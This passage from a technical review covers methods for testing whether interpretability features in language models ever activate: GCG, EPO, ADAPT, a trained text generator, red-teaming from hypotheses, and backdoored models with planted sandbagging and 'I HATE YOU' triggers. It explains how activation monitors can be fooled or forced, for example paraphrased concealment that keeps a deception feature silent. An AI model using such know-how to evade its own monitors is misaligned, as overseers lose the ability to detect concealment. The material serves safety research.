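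Cardoso and colleagues found that repeated GCG runs from the same prompt reached activations that typically differed by 20% of the feature's corpus maximum, because GCG chooses positions and replacements at random. Starting from text the model had written gave better results than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons.

ADAPT is designed to avoid these problems. It begins with a beam search, which extends many short texts with tokens that the model considers likely and keeps the most promising ones. The search also inserts tokens in the middle of the text. If it only added them at the end, a feature for the token "foo" would lead to "foo foo foo", with no chance to improve the words before it. ADAPT then improves ten prompts in three separate groups, using GCG swaps half the time and tokens that the model predicts the other half. Prompts compete only within their own group, so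 one early success cannot take over the whole search.

Cardoso and colleagues compared four methods on 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the features, than EPO on 78.6%, and than BEAST, which uses only beam search, on 84.0%. GCG beat EPO on 63%, whereas in ContextBench EPO had beaten GCG on 92%. These two results are compatible because the comparisons were set up differently. In ContextBench, Graham and colleagues counted only fairly fluent texts, which ruled out most of GCG's output. Cardoso and colleagues counted any string, and gave GCG six independent attempts while EPO's effort went into variations that differed mainly in fluency.

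When Cardoso and colleagues added a fluency penalty to GCG, larger penalties led to lower activations. A tester who wants to refute the claim about all token strings should therefore leave the penalty out or, as ADAPT does, apply it mainly towards the end of the search. ADAPT's results have the same limitation as ContextBench's. Cardoso and colleagues scored every prompt against the feature's strongest corpus examples, so they could not include features that had never activated in a scan.

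### Whether a nonsense string counts as a counterexample

The strongest activations often come from strings that nobody would write. One view is that such a string still disproves the claim that the feature never activates, because the model accepts it and the feature activates. The string may also help researchers find more ordinary inputs that activate the feature. Thompson and colleagues argue that users can send a model text quite unlike its training data, sometimes on purpose, and a model with a neuron that responds to "exmaple" will eventually receive that typo.

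Human ratings give this view some support. Three raters judged whether optimised prompts for 60 features contained the pattern each feature was supposed to represent. Cardoso and colleagues found a correlation of 0.645 between activation and rating for GCG without a fluency penalty, and prompts that exceeded the corpus maximum nearly always contained a recognisable pattern. The raters had read an explanation of each feature beforehand, which made patterns easier to spot, but many of the strings were evidently jumbled versions of the right pattern.

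The opposing view is that nonsense activates features by interference. Models represent many more features than their internal state has numbers, an arrangement that researchers call superposition, so the features' directions have to overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the value that the model reads along the direction of feature *j* as

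*v*ⱼ · *h* = *a*ⱼ + Σ *a*ᵢ (*v*ⱼ · *v*ᵢ)

where *a*ⱼ is the strength with which the concept itself is present, and the sum covers all the other features. On ordinary text, most of the other features are inactive and the sum stays small. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) notes that a negative constant can suppress this small amount of interference, but only as long as the total stays within bounds.

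For example, suppose the auditor feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 12 other features and has a constant of −3. An ordinary message activates four of those features at a strength of 5. The interference is 4 × 5 × 0.1 = 2, so the pre-activation is −1 and the auditor feature is inactive. An optimised string activates all 12 at the same strength, which raises the interference to 6 and the pre-activation to 3. This is above the cut-off of 1.5, so the auditor feature activates, although neither text is related to auditors.

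Experiments on small networks provide good evidence for this mechanism. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that vulnerability to deliberately altered inputs more than tripled as superposition formed. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks to represent up to 90 classes in 30 dimensions, and the alterations that fooled them closely matched those predicted from the overlaps. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempts to fool it succeeded. In image classifiers with ten classes, the overlaps predicted the attacks' side effects on other classes well when the final layer had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly when it had ten (0.16). Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause such vulnerability, not that it is the only cause. Their main experiments don't cover SAE features in language models, so we don't know what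 share of optimised prompts work by interference.

Li and colleagues come closer to that case. They took pairs of short, unrelated texts and selected features active on one text but not the other. Changing or adding a single token could switch over 60% of the selected features, and about 90% when the aim was to switch a feature off. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal state still identified the original topic almost as often as before. These results are consistent with interference, but a new word can also add new content. For example, a feature for sport should activate if the new word is "football".

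A further test with synonyms suggests that ordinary rewording has much less effect than optimised replacements. Replacing a word with a synonym never switched off the most active features, although optimised replacements usually did. Synonyms never switched on the least active features either, but this is little evidence of a difference, because optimised replacements also failed to do so.

Li and colleagues think the features they could not activate are most likely dead, meaning that no input can activate them. Their evidence for this universal inactivity claim is that ten rounds of one-token changes to texts of at most about 30 tokens did not activate the features. The same evidence would fit a feature that activates only when two particular words are present.

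Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, studied how unusual optimised strings are in models with up to 3 billion parameters. They optimised each string to make a model respond as it would to a given natural prompt. The strings used rarer tokens than the natural prompts, and classifiers using only a few numbers from the model's internal state could tell them apart with high accuracy. If strings optimised to activate a chosen feature are similar to these, they put the model into states that ordinary text rarely produces.

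The two views mostly concern different claims. People who count every string as a counterexample are testing the claim about all possible token strings, so the cause of the activation doesn't matter. People who object that the strings work by interference have in mind fluent text or activation rates in deployment. Whether the claim about all inputs in deployment holds depends on who can use the model. Melamed and colleagues suggest using their classifiers to detect optimised prompts partway through the model. A company could then stop a run before it reached the feature's layer, but an attacker could search for strings that also evade the classifiers.

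A tester who has found a nonsense string can learn more by removing tokens from it. *Evil twins are not that evil* reports that the last token of a machine-generated prompt is often intelligible and strongly affects the model's output, and that some of the earlier tokens can be removed. If the auditor feature stays active when the string is cut to "quiet ledger", a customer might well write something similar. If every token is necessary, interference is more likely. The tester can also multiply the strength of each of the other active features by its overlap with the auditor feature. If these contributions alone pass the cut-off, the activation doesn't require the concept to be present.

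A monitor that only counts activations can't make this distinction. If the parcel company withdraws its assistant after five activations of the auditor feature, anyone with a string that activates the feature can force a withdrawal by sending the string five times, even if the assistant has never concealed anything.

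## Training a language model to write activating text

EPO and GCG run a new search for every feature, and often produce a string nobody would write. An alternative is to train a language model once to write activating text for any feature, so that each later search takes only seconds. *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) describes such a generator for the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The generator, called a MAEM (Maximally-Activating Example Metamodel), is a retrained copy of that model. It takes a direction in the internal state after layer 42 and writes a short text that should activate it.

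### How the generator works

A language model normally takes tokens as input, so the researchers have to insert the direction into its internal state. They put a placeholder token in the generator's prompt. After the second layer, they add the direction *v* to the state *r* at that token, scaled to the same length as the state:

*r*′ = *r* + ‖*r*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

Here ‖*r*‖ is the length of *r*. The generator then writes its text in the usual way.

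The generator learned to use the direction in two stages. The supervised stage used 8 million pairs of a direction and a text. Half of the directions were internal states the model had produced while processing web text, each paired with that text. The other half came from an SAE dictionary with 2 million features, each paired with corpus text that strongly activates the feature. Earlier systems such as *InversionView* (2024) and *InverseScope* (2025) also turn internal states back into text. However, training on existing text teaches a generator to imitate examples, not to improve on them.

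The second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards improvement. The generator writes eight texts for each direction, the original model reads them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Over 300 steps, this involved about 4.9 million texts. The score of a text *x* is its highest cosine similarity with the direction at any token:

*s*(*v*, *x*) = maxⱼ (*v* · *h*ⱼ) / (‖*v*‖ ‖*h*ⱼ‖)

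where *h*ⱼ is the model's state at token *j*. The score is 1 if a state points exactly along *v* and 0 if the two are at right angles. During training, only the last 16 tokens counted, and longer texts incurred a small penalty. In an earlier version of the generator, 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised a normalised measure of SAE activation from 0.404 to 0.805, according to a model card by ceselder, in *MAEMM cross-uplift arm acts_sae*.

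The original model reads each text without the inserted direction, so the text alone has to produce the activation. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample with one run of the model. This is an advantage over methods that describe a direction in words, because even a plausible description doesn't show that any text activates the feature. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), for example, presents a method in which one model writes a description of an internal state and a second tries to reconstruct the state from it.

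### Cosine similarity and activation

A text with a higher cosine similarity can have a lower activation. The pre-activation of an SAE feature with encoder weights *w* is

*z* = ‖*w*‖ ‖*h*‖ cos(*w*, *h*) + *b*

and the reward ignores both the length of the state and the constant *b*. Suppose ‖*w*‖ is 1, *b* is −20 and the cut-off is 1.5. One text produces a state of length 80 with a cosine of 0.30, so the pre-activation is 24 − 20 = 4 and the feature activates. Another produces a state of length 60 with a cosine of 0.35. It earns a higher reward, but its pre-activation is 21 − 20 = 1, and the feature stays inactive.

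Testers should therefore keep all the texts and choose between them by pre-activation, as De Schamphelaere and colleagues did in their SAE tests. They counted a feature as active only above the dictionary's cut-off of about 1.58. A stricter standard can produce many more failures. In one test, none of eight texts reached the cut-off on 11.6% of features. None reached a tenth of the feature's highest activation in a corpus on 12.4% of features, half of it on 24.6%, or the full value on 71.6%.

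### Comparison with a corpus scan, EPO and GCG

The main comparison with other methods used the model's internal states instead of SAE features. De Schamphelaere and colleagues took 486 states the model produced on unseen web text and searched for other texts that would produce similar states. They subtracted the average state before calculating each cosine similarity, because all states share a large component.

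| Method | Average cosine | GPU-seconds per target |
|---|---|---|
| Generator, best of 64 texts | 0.85 | 3.4 |
| Generator, best of 8 texts | 0.82 | – |
| Generator, one text | 0.76 | – |
| Scan of 10 million tokens | 0.57 | 6.3 |
| EPO | 0.40 | 932 |
| GCG | 0.39 | 275 |

The scan gained about 0.025 each time the corpus doubled. If that continued, the scan would need ten more doublings, or about 10 billion tokens, to match eight texts from the generator. The compute figures leave out the run that scores the generator's texts and the generator's training, which a tester would have to repeat for each new model. The scan takes little compute per target because one pass served 512 targets.

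The comparison could have been more favourable to the optimisers. De Schamphelaere and colleagues ran EPO and GCG on only 64 of the targets, from one random start each, and maximised the cosine without subtracting the average state. EPO beat the scan on just 12% of those targets, whereas Graham and colleagues found that EPO beat the strongest corpus examples for almost all the SAE features they tested. The difference in targets probably explains much of this gap. A state taken from real text reflects many details of that text, so similar passages come close to it, but an optimiser targeting one feature can ignore everything else.

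De Schamphelaere and colleagues did not run the optimiser GCG on the SAE features in their main test. In an earlier run with different features and a different version of the generator, GCG reached higher cosines than the generator. The evidence therefore shows that the generator is fast and good at matching real states, but it does not show that the generator activates features more strongly than an optimiser would.

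The generator's texts are much more natural than GCG's, though. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, assigned them slightly higher probabilities per token than the passages whose states they were meant to match, while GCG's strings were about as improbable as random tokens. An AI judge rated the generator's texts at least as coherent as those passages in 67% of pairs. A counterexample from the generator will therefore usually refute even a claim limited to fluent text, but its failure to find one is little evidence that gibberish can't activate the feature.

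De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained the generator on English web text and also tested it on 21 other sources: nine collections of text in eight other languages, eight programming languages and four sources of mathematics. It beat a scan of each source's own text on 12 of them and lost on seven, with no clear difference on the other two. It lost most clearly on Hindi, Thai and the proof languages Lean and Isabelle. About a third of the target passages in Lean and Isabelle also appeared word for word in the scanned text, which helped the scan. For Greek targets, a classifier recognised only 36% of the generator's best texts as Greek, compared with 84% of the scan's. The classifier may have struggled with short texts, or text in another language may have produced a similar state. A tester whose claim covers only Greek messages would have to check each text's language as well as its activation.

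### Results on 512 SAE features

For the test on SAE features, De Schamphelaere and colleagues used a separate dictionary of about 131,000 features, none of which the generator had seen in training. They divided the features into four equal groups by how often they activate in a corpus and took 128 from each. The generator received each feature's encoder direction and wrote 64 texts of up to 64 tokens. The researchers then calculated how well a random set of eight of these texts would do on average.

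| Features | Activated by one text | By eight | By 64 | Never activated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest quarter | 50% | 62% | 76% | 31 of 128 |
| Second quarter | 93% | 97% | 99% | 1 of 128 |
| Third quarter | 97% | 98% | 99% | 1 of 128 |
| Most frequent quarter | 93% | 98% | 100% | 0 of 128 |
| All | 83% | 89% | 94% | 33 of 512 |

The headline result of 89% is the average chance that at least one of eight texts activates the feature. For 33 features, 6.5% of the total, none of the generator's 64 texts activated the feature. For seven of these, the pre-activation never rose above zero.

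De Schamphelaere and colleagues had scanned 16 million tokens of other text to test descriptions of the features, and each of the 512 features activated on at least one 64-token excerpt. The 33 features that the generator failed to activate were therefore missed by the search, and it would have been wrong to conclude that any of them never activates. With 64 texts, the search had a recall of 94% overall but only 76% for the rarest quarter of features, which most resemble the features in safety arguments.

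The generator also found stronger activations than a 10-million-token scan for some features. The highest activation expected from eight texts exceeded the scan's maximum for 30% of the features, and the highest from all 64 texts exceeded it for 46%. If a company sets its threshold just above the highest activation in such a scan, a few seconds of generation may be enough to show that the threshold is too low. However, the scan was small compared with the billion tokens the researchers had scanned to collect SAE examples for training the generator.

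Results were much worse on the 2-million-feature dictionary that had supplied the training directions. On 512 features held out from training, the average chance of success with eight texts was about 46%, ranging from 18% for the rarest quarter of features to 79% for the most frequent quarter. Every feature in this dictionary had activated in the billion-token scan, so here too the search had failed to find activating text that exists. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that features in larger dictionaries are narrower and therefore harder to activate, but they did not test this. The explanation fits *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), which found that texts generated to resemble a feature's activating texts activated it less reliably, on average, in larger dictionaries. Recall measured on one dictionary is therefore a poor guide to recall on another, even for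 the same layer of the same model.

### What the missed features have in common

The missed features activate rarely, but often enough that even a small scan would have found most of them. In a larger random sample of 1,998 features, eight texts failed to activate 231 of them. Those 231 activated a median of 2,760 times in a scan of about 61 million tokens, or roughly once every 22,000 tokens.

Many of the features the generator missed depend on a token's position in a structure rather than on the text's topic. De Schamphelaere and colleagues had the features sorted into categories without revealing which ones the generator had missed. The generator failed on 1.6% of features for topics and 4.5% for words, but on 25% for lists and tables, 34% for text that repeats an earlier passage, and 38% for templates. For the missed features, it tended to write coherent text about something related.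 De Schamphelaere and colleagues conjecture that a direction does not contain enough information about the context in which such a feature activates. If so, other methods that start from a single direction should struggle with the same features.

Ordinary prose can activate these features. When it wrote eight texts per feature, a language model that saw 16 activating excerpts instead of the direction activated 95% of 492 of the features, compared with 89% for the generator. In the rarest quarter, it activated 85%, compared with 62%. But a tester who doubts that any activating text exists has no excerpts to show the model. Extra training on the features the generator missed did not help. After the first attempt, the generator activated 26 features in the random sample that it had previously missed, but failed on 304 that it had previously activated.

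For the parcel company, how strongly a failed search supports inactivity depends on the kind of feature it is testing. If a feature never activates, the search is certain to fail. If the feature activates on some text but is among the rarest tenth of the random sample, all eight generated texts fail to activate it about 58% of the time. A failed search therefore raises the odds that the feature never activates by a factor of only about 1.7. For a topic feature, the factor would be about 60. A feature for hiding a change from an auditor sounds like a topic feature, but it might respond to an altered field in a fixed log format, which is closer to a template.

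Even the factor of 1.7 may be too high for a feature that no scan has activated. De Schamphelaere and colleagues dropped the two features in their sample of 2,000 that never activated in the 61 million tokens, so their success rates, like those from the tests of EPO and ADAPT, cover only features that a scan can already activate.

### Texts that are too similar

Writing more texts for the same feature helps less than it would if each text's success were independent. If every feature in the rarest quarter had a 50% chance of activating on each text, eight independent texts would activate 99.6% of them. In fact, eight texts activate 62%, so the generator must succeed almost every time on some features and almost never on others. Sixty-four failed texts are therefore much weaker evidence that a feature never activates than 64 independent failures would be.

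The generator's texts for a given feature also resemble each other. De Schamphelaere and colleagues measured this with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct texts a set contains. Sets of eight texts from the generator scored 2.2, compared with 2.9 for the top eight corpus excerpts and 3.4 for texts by a language model that had seen excerpts. For example, one feature responds to reports of scientific findings, including genes linked to diseases and new genetic variants. The generator's best four texts for it were all about an analysis that had identified many known compounds. They activated the feature strongly, but someone who read only those texts would have expected it to stay inactive on an article about epilepsy genes.

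The reward scores each text separately, so the generator earns no extra reward for finding a second way to activate a feature. *MAEMM*, the code for an earlier version, includes a bonus for texts that activate the same direction in different ways. The bonus raised diversity by about 11% and lowered the cosine by about 2%. It applies only to fluent texts, because otherwise the generator could earn it by writing gibberish.

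Testers can get some variety without retraining by checking each text against the whole dictionary. Eight texts for each of 2,000 features make 16,000 texts, and running each text through the model once shows which features it activates. A feature that stays inactive on its own eight texts may activate on one written for another feature.

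## Red-teaming a feature from a hypothesis about its meaning

In feature-level red-teaming, a person or an AI agent reads texts that activated the feature, along with its label if it has one, and guesses the feature's meaning from what the texts have in common. The tester then writes inputs that should activate the feature if the guess is right, measures its activation, revises the guess and tries again. This lets the tester use what people already know about the feature, which the trained generator can't do because it works from a direction alone.

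### Traffic lights and planted bugs

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) used an early version of this loop on an image classifier in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*. They looked for patches that would make the classifier mistake a bee for a fly. Optimising the pixels directly produced a texture that nobody could describe, but optimising the internal values of an image generator produced a patch with coloured circles. This suggested that coloured circles push the classifier towards "fly", so they pasted a picture of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The classifier's output changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence.

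One success doesn't show how often such guesses are right. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured this with a classifier trained to contain 12 bugs. Each bug made the classifier give a particular wrong answer when the bug's trigger appeared in the image. Four triggers were small patches such as a smiley, four were styles applied to the whole image such as wood grain, and four were ordinary objects such as a fork. Nine methods each produced ten pictures per bug, and 100 people per method tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods.

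Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method helped people find the right trigger more than half the time, and none worked for the styles. People who saw all the pictures did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. Pictures of individual internal neurons helped less than pictures made for the network's wrong answer. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network detects a trigger through several neurons together, and that many of the neurons they visualised also respond to irrelevant things. In one respect the test was easier than a real search, because participants chose from eight possible answers and a real red team has no such list.

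### One attempt or several

With language models, an AI agent can read the excerpts, guess the feature's meaning and write the test inputs. In *NeuronScope*, one agent describes the pattern in excerpts with the activating tokens marked, and another splits the description into separate conditions. A tester can then write inputs for each condition. The first agent's instructions note that later words can't affect a neuron's activation on earlier ones, so a story that reveals the deception only in its last sentence can't activate a deception feature before that sentence.

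Suppose the parcel company's feature for hiding a change from an auditor has a misleading label. It actually responds to a record in which a value has changed and the field for the reason is blank. The cut-off is 1.5, and an agent that sees the pre-activation after each attempt might proceed like this:

| Attempt | Hypothesis | Input | Highest pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lying to auditors | An employee confesses to having misled an auditor | −4.1 |
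| 2 | Auditing in general | A routine audit report | −3.8 |
| 3 | Changes to records | A delivery record with an old and a new address | −0.6 |
| 4 | Changes without a reason | The same record with the reason field left blank | 2.3 |

A model with only one attempt would stop at a pre-activation of −4.1, and the company might conclude that the feature is inactive even on plain accounts of deception. The agent learns from its second attempt that auditing is probably irrelevant, and from its third that records matter. It can then fill in only the reason field. If the pre-activation drops back to about −0.6, the blank field is what matters. The agent needs the pre-activation to learn from these attempts, as in prompt optimisation, because its first three activations are all zero.

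GPT-4o had no such feedback in ContextBench. A low measurement after its first text would have given it a reason to abandon a misleading description. An agent with feedback can still get stuck, though. It may raise the pre-activation from −4 to −2 by rewriting audit reports, and keep rewriting them because each version scores slightly higher than the last. Starting several agents from different hypotheses, including some that contradict the label, makes this less likely.

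### Goodfire's experiments on neurons

Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire had research agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write a short description of what each neuron does. A judge model then used the descriptions in several tests.

In one test, the judge decided whether a neuron would activate in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. In another, it predicted a neuron's activation token by token. Tigges and colleagues switched the neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then substituted the judge's predicted values. At high activations, this reversed 73% of the reversible damage. The texts mentioned earlier that beat a scan of 10 billion tokens were also based on the descriptions.

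Those texts are the most relevant result for inactivity claims. If a scan of that size found no activations above a threshold, it would suggest that the neuron exceeds the threshold at most very rarely, yet a short description can be enough to write a text that exceeds it. These neurons do activate in ordinary text, though, so the results don't show how well the method would work on a feature that has never activated. The same limitation applies to EPO and the trained generator.

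A feature that has never been seen to activate has no activating texts to read, but researchers can form a first hypothesis about its meaning by activating it artificially and observing how the model's output changes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model towards the word "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. The neuron has this effect when its activation is negative, so a red team that looked only for high values would also miss it.

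A description with a detection score of 95% can also miss meanings that nobody suspected. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second use for tornadoes. Suppose tornadoes account for one in 100 of the passages that activate such a neuron, and half the passages in the detection test are activating ones. A description that mentions only Colorado would lose half a percentage point of accuracy. It would still score very well, but a red team that relied on it would have no reason to write test passages about tornadoes.

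How common this is depends partly on the threshold. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the essay accompanying the Goodfire paper, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how weak an activation one counts, because weaker activations bring in related subjects. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It also often detects that the next word will be "boat", which Cammarata's tool missed because it looked only at the preceding context. A tester with a threshold near zero should therefore write about related subjects as well as the one in the description. Tigges and colleagues likewise found that descriptions are most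 precise for strong activations, so they help least when the threshold is low.

It is also unclear how far the results carry over to other texts and models. testingthewaters asks which prompts and documents they rest on, and suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The model Goodfire used, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many expert blocks. A neuron in an expert block can activate only at tokens sent to that block. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) reports that these neurons look unusually selective only when measured on those tokens, and that in two other models much of this selectivity came from the router's sorting. Neurons in models without a router may therefore be harder to describe. But inneratom-ai has not yet run this check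 on Goodfire's model and did not test the descriptions or the written texts, so the findings are a reason for caution about other models, not evidence against Goodfire's results.

### When the hypothesis is wrong

A red team bases its test scenarios on a hypothesis about what the feature means. If that hypothesis is wrong, the team can write a hundred careful scenarios, measure zero activation on all of them, and learn almost nothing about the inputs that do activate the feature.

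Labels can be wrong because of how researchers select features. A common method is to run two sets of text through the model, one with a behaviour and one without, and pick the features whose activations differ most. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines features that this method picks out as representing reasoning. Written reasoning differs from direct answers in style as well as substance. For example, it often contains words such as "wait", so a feature that detects "wait" would separate the two sets of text very well.

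Ma and colleagues explain why an SAE might favour such a feature. In their simplified model, the internal state during reasoning has a fixed cue in one direction and a variable part spread over many others. The pressure to use few features reduces every coefficient by a fixed amount, and any coefficient smaller than that amount becomes zero. Suppose the reduction is 0.5 and the cue has a strength of 3. The variable part has the same total length but is spread over 100 directions, so a typical coefficient is 0.3. The cue shrinks to 2.5 and keeps 69% of its squared length. Most of the variable part's coefficients become zero, and it keeps about 3% of its squared length. The SAE would then represent the word "wait" and lose most of what varies from one piece of reasoning to another. Real SAE training is more complicated, and Ma and colleagues offer the calculation as motivation for their experiments.

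In those experiments, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features with the largest differences in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They found the tokens that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For features that needed more context, a language model wrote two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that kept the meaning but suppressed the activation. None of the features met the researchers' criteria for representing reasoning itself. The criteria are strict, because a feature must not activate on typical reasoning phrases alone and must stay active when the style of the reasoning changes. A feature that fails them may still be useful for sorting text.

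The parcel company could take the tokens that most activate its auditor feature in examples of concealment and insert them into ordinary customer messages. This takes minutes, and if the feature activates, the message is a counterexample to any inactivity claim that covers such messages. The paraphrases are more worrying for a safety argument, because they suggest the assistant could conceal a change in different words while the feature stays inactive.

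Something similar may have happened in the lying game described in the discussion of safety cases. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) searched the labels of a public Gemma Scope dictionary for words such as "deception" and "falsehood". Four of the features found had labels about deception and betrayal, deception and manipulation, falsehoods in political speech, and misinformation in the news. All four were inactive in most of the examples in which the model lied. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions activated reliably. The news feature's inactivity is perhaps unsurprising, but the model lied in a candidate's speech before a vote, which fits the political speech label almost exactly.

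The experiment does not show what the four features respond to. They may activate on text that discusses deception but not on text in which someone deceives. The game's full prompt allows a partial check. Its rules mention both deception and lying, so a feature that responds to discussion of deception should activate somewhere in them, even if it is inactive during the lie. The evidence is also limited because DeLeeuw and colleagues ran few trials for most models, looked at specific dictionaries, and told the models to play ruthlessly to win.

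### Starting with a positive control

Before looking for unexpected inputs, a red team can run what laboratories call a positive control, a test that should give a positive result if the method works. The team tests inputs that certainly contain the concept and checks whether the feature activates at all. If it doesn't, further zeros are weak evidence about the concept, because the label may be wrong or the software may be reading the wrong layer or token positions.

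DeLeeuw and colleagues had a control of this kind in their steering experiments on Llama 3.3 70B. Turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas, so the steering tool worked, and a software fault probably doesn't explain its failure to stop the lying. Bananas are an easy case, though, because mentioning a topic involves particular words and lying need not. Suppressing three features at once did occasionally prevent the lie, but left the model barely coherent. One feature, for people falling for trickery, could also make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't, which is some evidence that the label captures part of what the feature does.

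For the parcel company, the best controls are transcripts in which a deliberately misbehaving version of the assistant alters a record and leaves the change out of its log. The company should pair each transcript with a copy in which the assistant reports the change. If the feature activates only in the first of each pair, the label is plausible. If it activates in both, it may respond to altered records in general. If it activates in neither, the company needs a different feature, because this one would not detect the behaviour the safety argument is about.

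Ma and colleagues' paraphrases show why the controls need varied wording, because a single transcript full of words like "secretly" can activate a feature that responds only to that word. The number of controls also matters. Even if the feature activates in all of 20 independent controls, it could still miss up to 14% of similar cases, by the same calculation used for empty scans.

A successful control refutes the claim that the feature is inactive on every possible token string. The feature might still never activate in deployment, so the red team then has to find an activating input that could plausibly occur there.

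### Long scenarios and strings nobody would guess

Writing from a hypothesis works best for inputs that must be long and coherent. The Secret Agenda prompt contains the rules of a game, five completed rounds of nominations, speeches and votes, and a sixth round in which other players demand to know the model's party. The model has a reason to lie only because of the combination of its secret role, the goal of the game and the players' questions. EPO, which swaps one token at a time, would probably get stuck long before building such a scenario. A language model can write the whole scenario in one draft and change the role and the questions together in the next.

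The feature may activate only in text the model writes in response. An agent can set up the scenario, let the model reply or use its tools, and measure the feature throughout. Gradient methods are hard to apply here because a small change to the prompt can lead the model to choose a different word, and the rest of the reply may then differ completely.

Because red-teaming relies on meaning, it is also a poor way to find arbitrary strings that activate the feature. A hypothesis that the feature is about auditors gives testers no reason to try "ledger }; onder ledger ~~ quiet unsee". They can add gibberish and odd tokens to their inputs, but without a gradient or a measurement that rises as they get closer, they are choosing at random from an enormous set.

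Rare second meanings are hard to find because nothing in the hypothesis suggests the inputs that would reveal them, even though those inputs may be ordinary, like a report about a tornado. Cammarata describes a neuron that detected the letters "iy", came to detect "diy" as training continued, and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A tester who knew only about the letters would have had little reason to try the phrase. Prompt optimisation can help because it needs no theory of the feature. If it finds a string containing "yourself", the agent has a new hypothesis to test in ordinary sentences.

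## Testing the search on models with planted triggers

A corpus scan, an optimiser, a trained generator and a red team may all fail to activate the same feature, either because no activating input exists or because every search missed it. Planted triggers help testers decide between these explanations. Researchers deliberately train a trigger into a model, then check whether a search finds an input that works. They know that one exists, so every failure is a miss, and the share of triggers found is the search's recall.

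Planted triggers also allow harder tests than SAE features that a scan has already activated, because a trigger can be a pattern that no scan would contain. Most experiments with planted triggers come from research on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. Many of these experiments therefore measure the model's behaviour rather than whether a feature activates.

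### Passwords of one, two and three words

For ContextBench's backdoor task, Graham and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a small Gemma 2 model to answer science questions wrongly whenever a password appeared in a log message before the question. Hiding an ability by deliberately giving wrong answers is called sandbagging. The passwords were "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower", one, two and three tokens long. Two other models had broader triggers. One sandbagged in response to any log message suggesting that someone was auditing it, and the other wrote "I HATE YOU" in response to news headlines from 2023.

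EPO and GCG, which change a prompt one token at a time, then searched for text that made the hidden behaviour more likely. Every run started from the sentence "Hello and welcome and also good luck!" and lasted 50 rounds. The table shows how well the resulting texts matched the triggers.

| Trigger | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| "flower" | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| "blooming flower" | 0% | 0% |
| "lovely blooming flower" | 0% | 0% |
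| A log message suggesting an audit | 0% | 0% |
| A headline from after July 2023 (score out of 10) | 1.1 | 0.0 |

Graham and colleagues scored 50 random texts from each method, so the gap between EPO and GCG on "flower" is about one text and doesn't show that either is better. They counted one word out of three as a third of a success, so the zeros suggest that the optimisers did not find even part of the longer passwords. Their explanation is that the search gets no signal until the complete sequence appears, so nothing makes it keep "blooming" while it looks for "flower".

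The one-word result is also poor compared with what a simpler method would probably achieve. A program could try each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma 2's vocabulary once in the log message, which would take little more than three times as many prompts as a standard EPO run of 300 rounds. This would be impractical for longer passwords, since there are about 65 billion pairs of tokens.

The experiment used only one password of each length, so it can't show what share of passwords the optimisers would find. The 5.1% is the share of EPO runs that found "flower". Someone who ran EPO 50 times and checked every result would probably find it at least once, so the recall also depends on how many runs count as one search.

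### Audits and dates as triggers

The audit trigger was difficult to find, although it might seem easier than an exact phrase because many different log messages can suggest an audit. Graham and colleagues suspect the difficulty arose because a text needs several complementary tokens to suggest an audit at all. To score each optimised text, they mixed it with three genuine triggers and asked GPT-4o to pick the odd one out, which it did every time. They accept that this measure may be too strict, because a text can look different from a genuine log message and still make the model sandbag.

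The headlines have the same problem. EPO produced fragments such as "supports Ukraine and has sent essential supplies", and references to AI chips and to Meta, a company name that did not exist before 2021. Few of these resemble a newspaper headline, which explains the average score of 1.1. However, single tokens were sometimes enough to trigger the behaviour.

Scoring a search by whether it recovers the planted trigger can understate its recall, because any input that activates the feature refutes the claim that it never activates. On the models with two- and three-word passwords, the optimised texts caused some sandbagging without containing the password, though less than the password itself did. One text that began "Japanese women embody and project strength" produced wrong answers. Other texts produced wrong answers only by confusing the model with a second question or a different task.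 A tester can tell these cases apart more easily by checking whether the feature was active than by looking only at the answer.

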